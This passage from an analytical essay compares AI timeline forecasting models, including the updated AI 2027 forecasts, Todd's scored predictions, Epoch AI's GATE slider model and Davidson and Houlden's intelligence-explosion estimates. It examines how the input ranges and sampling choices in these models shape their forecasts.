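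Their own model had made this look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's distribution, the fastest of theirs, had given a probability of less than 4% to a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

They left the model's distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. This milestone means AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

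All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Filtering is the right way to update if the equations are sound and the distributions cover the truth. But it relies heavily on the runs that the forecasters had thought least likely. Out of every 10,000 runs from Kokotajlo's distributions, fewer than 400 would have reached a factor of 1.7, and fewer still would match it closely. The new forecast therefore depends on the tail of each distribution, which people usually think about less carefully than the middle. Lifland and colleagues also consider that the model may be wrong, in which case the surviving runs could match the evidence for the wrong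 reasons. When they required the runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May as well, the predicted dates moved later, because the May figure implies slower growth since the spring. They also compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

The 35 to 65% figure also depends on how soon a superhuman AI researcher leads to AI that beats experts in every field, which the new evidence didn't test. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often think the delay will come afterward, for example because AI needs data from fields where data are slow to collect. In the model, the later milestone soon follows the superhuman researcher, so filtering for fast research brings both forward. If that step instead depended on something unrelated to AI research, the same evidence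 would bring the later milestone forward only as much as it did the superhuman researcher.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam is more skeptical of the forecasts. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. METR's study of Anthropic partly avoids Naam's objection to test tasks because it examined the pace of research in a real company, but it relied on estimates of AI's contribution rather than direct measurement.

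### How the forecasts have scored

Some AI forecasts from 2025 can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of them with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath tests mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
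| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
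| When AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people did on both tests, but still fell far short of the actual pace.

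The outcomes show that many distributions were centered too low, and some also gave too little probability to fast progress. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, that forecast scores 0.86. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

Todd's intervals did less badly. They contained three of the five outcomes, and the two that missed were much too slow. If they were meant to be 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five independent questions about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of overconfidence.

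The questions weren't independent, though. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. One wrong belief can therefore explain several misses, and counting each miss separately overstates how much we can learn about a forecaster from the record.

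In the toy model, the target is 22 months away at METR's recent doubling time, 40 months away at its long-run doubling time, and about 31 months away at a doubling time midway between them. Someone who thinks that one of the two trends will hold should use a distribution with two peaks, because a log-normal centered between the two doubling times gives the most weight to an outcome that neither trend supports.

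Todd's other mistake was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. When a test score is low, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. An analyst who puts a bell curve on future scores in percentage points could make the same mistake.

### What the scores can't show about models

Most of the forecasts that Todd scored came from survey respondents and panelists, who may not have used a model at all. Their errors are therefore weak evidence about whether sampling inputs from distributions works. A fair test would compare model-based and intuitive forecasts of the same events, made at the same time by similar people.

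*AI 2027* is the main model-based forecast in the comparison, and it predicted faster progress overall than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by early 2026 measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90% in August 2026. Revenue exceeded the forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

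The overall score depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had gone at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace when they grouped the predictions by category, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Sognnaes and Peters found a similar sensitivity when they weighted climate scenarios by model or by study.

A scenario also describes only one path from a distribution of possible outcomes. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their modal, or most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now, so the distribution has a long late tail and most of the probability lies after the mode. A forecaster with such a distribution should expect progress to be slower than in the scenario, so progress at 75% of the scenario's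 pace is consistent with that distribution.

The probability of less than 4% is a better test because it came from a model, concerned a definite quantity and applied to a date within three months of the forecast. If AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026, a 4% forecast scores 0.92, close to the worst possible. If the total acceleration was only 1.3 times, near the low end of what METR considered possible, the same forecast scores 0.002. Nobody observed the acceleration directly, so a forecaster can't learn much from the score until people agree on how large it was.

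Since August 2026, the authors have also made their more important forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. As with the climate scenarios of 2000, this means they don't have to predict government policy. But if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts properly. If there is no slowdown, the 35 to 65% forecast can be scored at the end of 2027. If AI that can automate all white-collar work has arrived by then, the author who said 65% will score 0.12 and the one who said 35% will score 0.42. If it hasn't, their scores will be reversed.

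## AI timeline models that sweep ranges or leave inputs to the user

Some AI timeline models provide no forecast to score because their makers let readers choose the inputs. Readers adjust each input with a slider on a website, and the graphs update. Epoch AI built an interactive playground of this kind for Davidson's takeoff model and put it beside the Monte Carlo results, which it considered a good summary of the most plausible scenarios under the model. In 2025, Epoch AI released a larger model of its own, with a playground but no Monte Carlo analysis of the inputs.

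Moving sliders is exploration without likelihoods. Each slider has a lowest and a highest value, and nothing on it shows which positions are probable.

### How GATE works

The 2025 model is called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. As *GATE* (2025) describes it, the model simulates AI and the world economy together in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise the amount of effective compute.
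2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger fraction of the tasks people are paid for.
3. Automation raises economic output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

Each year, an imaginary planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests, aiming to maximize the value of consumption over time. The model has no random draws, so the same inputs always give the same path.

Epoch AI calls these paths "conditional forecasts" and says they are not its own forecasts. It trusts the general patterns more than the numbers. The computer sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, so Epoch AI advises users who see a strange result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result still appears.

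### Where the limits on the sliders come from

Epoch AI publishes a default value and a permitted range for most inputs. The reasons for the ranges vary a great deal:

| Input | Default | Permitted range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP | Ajeya Cotra's estimates, based on the brain and evolution |
| Best possible algorithms, compared with those of 2025 | 10,000 times as efficient | 50 to 100 million times | Rough arguments from image recognition, the brain and past progress |
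| Yearly spending on software research at the start | $5 billion | $1 billion to $25 billion | Five times less or more than the default |
| Yearly discount on future consumption | 5% | 3 to 7% | Rates that developed countries use |
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105 trillion to $115 trillion | World Bank data, with a few years' growth |

World output is known fairly precisely, so its range covers little more than measurement error. The range for training compute covers a disagreement about how much computation AI needs, with estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred million. Sampling both sliders uniformly would treat measurement error and this disagreement as the same kind of uncertainty.

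Some limits on inputs are also there for numerical reasons. One input sets how gradually automation spreads as compute grows. *GATE* recommends keeping it within its range partly because low values make automation "jumpy", which makes the planner's problem harder to solve. But that difficulty isn't evidence against a sudden jump in automation, which is one of the futures that people worry about.

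(At least one published range contains a slip. The default for the returns to spending on software research is 0.0625 in the table of inputs, below the lower limit of 0.14. The accompanying explanation gives 0.14 as the default, so the two numbers were probably swapped.)

### What one limit excludes

A rough calculation shows how much the range for training compute matters. GATE starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It also lets AI make up for less training by computing for longer when it works on a task, which at the default settings is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI has estimated, then

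years to full automation = (log10 of compute needed − 25.7 − 2.5) / log10(12).

| Effective compute needed | Full automation at this rate |
|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP (outside the range) | Mid-2027 |
| 10^33 FLOP (lower limit) | Mid-2029 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | Late 2032 |
| 10^41 FLOP (upper limit) | Late 2036 |

GATE's dates will differ from these because its planner can invest faster or slower than assumed here. The requirement in the first row was the median in the aggressive version of Davidson's analysis, and a forecaster who later updated Davidson's model used 10^32, which is also below the lowest value GATE accepts. Davidson counts computation with older algorithms, so converting to GATE's units would make both figures even smaller. A user who holds either view can't enter it in GATE to see what it implies.

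The default inputs also matter, because every user starts with them and many probably change only one or two. Forecasters who compare models quote 2034, the year that GATE's median inputs produce, as its prediction. They leave out Epoch AI's disclaimer, much as people quoted the 43% emissions cut without the IPCC's warning about medians.

### Bundles, beliefs and single sliders

Users of GATE can also load ready-made bundles that set the inputs to their 5th-percentile, median or 95th-percentile values from published estimates. The low and high bundles don't give the ends of a 90% interval for the result. Suppose the result is a sum of independent inputs with equally wide bell curves. If three inputs are all at their 95th percentiles, the chance of a higher result is about 1 in 460. With ten inputs, it is about one in ten million. In GATE, the inputs also affect the result in different directions.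 A low training requirement speeds up automation, while a low return on research slows it down, so a bundle of low values needn't give an extreme result.

The probabilities in GATE describe what its simulated investors believe. With an optional setting, a user can specify that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will do everything. Investors then spend more cautiously, but AI still ends up doing everything because the model always uses the highest level of automation on the list. Even if the user gave full automation a 1% chance, it would happen in every run that lasted long enough.

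(Epoch AI's worked example also handles the investors' learning incorrectly. Once AI passes 50% of tasks, the documentation changes the two remaining probabilities to 55% and 45%. The formula in *GATE* gives 60% and 40%.)

With ten inputs and five positions for each, people who move one slider at a time would try only 41 of the nearly ten million combinations. The effect of moving a slider also depends on where the others are set. One visitor to the AI Futures Project's website turned off the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved to 2042. Kokotajlo made the same change, starting from his own inputs, and got 2034.

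### The size of a software intelligence explosion

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) mixes the two practices differently. The paper, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Better AI could then find better algorithms, which would improve AI further, even if nobody added any chips. Davidson and Houlden guess that this would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and think it somewhat unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into that time. They measure years of progress at recent rates, from chips and software combined.

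Their model has three main inputs: how much faster software improves once AI does the research, whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later, and how far software can improve before reaching a limit. They chose a range for each input and sampled it log-uniformly. Someone might sample this way just to explore the ranges, but they present the results as their own beliefs.

The range for the limit comes mostly from conversations. In a reply under the LessWrong version of the paper, a co-author explains that it came from asking various people how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the answers. The co-author calls these estimates "especially speculative" and says it is "totally fair" to argue that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

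That concession makes sense only if the range represents a belief. If the range were used only for exploration, widening it would cover more possible futures without making any of them more probable.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how far the 20% might move. An explosion can't squeeze in ten years of progress if software reaches its limit after eight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the limit lies between 5 and 20 years of progress away. Log-uniform sampling puts half the runs at ten years or more. To get 20% overall, 40% of those runs must be fast enough. If that 40% stays fixed, other choices give the following results:

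| How the distance to the limit is sampled | Runs with at least 10 years of room | Chance of squeezing in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 5 to 20 years | 50% | 20% |
| Even in years, 5 to 20 | 67% | 27% |
| Log-uniform, 2.5 to 40 years | 50% | 20% |
| Log-uniform, 5 to 80 years | 75% | 30% |
| Even in years, 5 to 80 | 93% | 37% |

Widening the range by the same factor at both ends changes nothing here, because ten years is the midpoint on a log scale. Critics who expect a more dramatic explosion specifically need a higher upper limit. The 60% figure is less sensitive, since nearly every run allows three years of progress. It would drop to about 56% with the range of 2.5 to 40 years and stay the same in the other rows.

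The table probably understates the effect of a distant limit. If progress slows as software nears its limit, moving the limit farther away would also make more runs fast enough.

METR's study of Anthropic has since changed Davidson's view of the other inputs. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than it had seemed, and the second only slightly stronger. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, though one could still appear later. The third step also looks stronger, because some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve.

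Davidson considers this evidence a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterward. The evidence also makes the inputs depend on each other, because the more someone doubts that AI's labor caused the recent acceleration, the more weight they have to give the third step. Sampling the steps independently would produce runs in which both effects are weak, which is inconsistent with what happened in 2026.

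### Exploratory studies of AI policy

Few researchers seem to have applied Robust Decision Making, or any similar method, to AI progress or AI policy. The AI models above mostly estimate dates and speeds and rarely compare possible government responses.

GATE comes closest, because users can tax hardware, subsidize research or cap the size of training runs. But it would be a poor tool for judging a cap. In the basic version, the planner already chooses the plan with the most valuable consumption, so a cap can only remove options. Apart from computational errors, "no cap" would do at least as well as "cap" in every run. A policy that does this across the full range of inputs is normally a safe choice, but here the result would arise because the model measures only consumption and has no way for AI to cause a disaster.

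The toy model shows what an exploratory study could add. An official who put the chance of a short doubling time between 10% and 60% couldn't choose between preparing now, at a cost of 1 unit, and waiting. But the agency could also watch METR's figures for six months and prepare only if the doubling time is 3.86 months or less. Rushing would raise the cost to 1.5 units, but the preparations would still finish in time.

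| Option | Regret if the doubling time is short | Regret if it is long |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Watch, then decide | 0.5 | 0 |

Watching is at least as good as waiting, and it is better than preparing now unless the chance of a short doubling time is above two-thirds. The official's entire range of 10% to 60% is below that threshold, so the official can choose without narrowing it.

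This holds only if six months of measurements are enough to settle the question. ErnestScribbler warns that the measured doubling time could be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks. Nobody outside METR can currently test for this bias. Even without it, if the true doubling time is close to 3.86 months, it would be hard to tell which side of the threshold it falls on.

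### Did the ranges from 2025 contain 3.6 months?

The doubling time of AI task length is one of the few inputs for which forecasters published a range before a new measurement arrived. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave an 80% interval and listed the METR estimates behind it, and Kinniment and colleagues later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Figure published in 2025 | Doubling time | Compared with 3.6 months |
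|---|---|---|
| METR, trend for 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | Too slow |
| METR, trend from 2024 onward | 3.5 months | Almost exact |
| METR, a separate coding test from late 2023 onward | 2.5 months | Too fast |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, 80% interval | 2.5 to 9 months, centered near 4.5 | Inside |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 5.5 months | Too slow |

Only Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range, and it contained the later value, at roughly the 30th percentile. The best single estimate was the one METR based on only a few data points. The AI Futures Project's end-of-year figure was further off than Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate from April.

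The interval described the doubling time in March 2025, though, and their model let it change afterward. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month, or by 2 months between March 2025 and November 2026. Leaving out the model's adjustment for AI speeding up research, its three branches imply these 80% intervals for November 2026:

- 2.5 to 9 months if doubling times stay constant;
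- 0.5 to 7 months if each is 10% shorter than the last;
- 4.5 to 11 months if each is 10% longer.

The first two contain 3.6 months. The third doesn't, but each forecaster had given it a probability of only 10%.

This is a lenient test. METR measured the recent pace on a new set of harder tasks, and one success is weak evidence for an interval whose upper end is nearly four times its lower end. A range of 1 to 100 months would also have passed. The result doesn't support the toy model's range of 3 to 12 months, because its lower end was chosen when the 3.6 months was already known. GATE and the Forethought model don't use this doubling time, so the new figure can't test their ranges directly.

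### The AI models compared

| Model | Key inputs | How the inputs are distributed | Where the ranges come from | Stated output | Belief or share of runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Doubling time of task length | Even over 3 to 12 months on four scales, or log-normal | Judgment, and METR's trends | AI meets the 24-month deadline in 9.6 to 52.8% of runs, or with 57% probability | Share of runs for the even samples, belief for the log-normal |
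| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Compute needed for AGI, and the gap between partial and full automation | Distributions that reflect Davidson's beliefs | Brain-based estimates and judgment | Median year of full automation: 2043 | Belief |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, 2025 | Doubling time, how it changes, and the time horizon required | Mostly log-normal, with some inputs fixed | METR's trends and judgment | Lifland's median for a superhuman coder: December 2028 | Belief, which Lifland then moved to 2030 |
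| AI Futures Model, 2025–26 | Time horizon or coding uplift required, and its growth | Separate distributions for each author | METR's data, staff surveys and intuitive guesses | Dates for an Automated Coder and later milestones | Belief, usually adjusted by hand |
| GATE, 2025 | Compute needed for full automation, returns to research, and economic inputs | No distributions, only a default and limits | Published estimates, rules of thumb and the needs of the software | One path of automation and growth for each set of inputs | Neither, since each result is a single conditional run |
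| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Initial speed-up, returns to research, and distance to the limit of software | Log-uniform | Interviews and judgment | About 60% for three years of progress in one, and about 20% for ten | Shares of runs, presented as beliefs |
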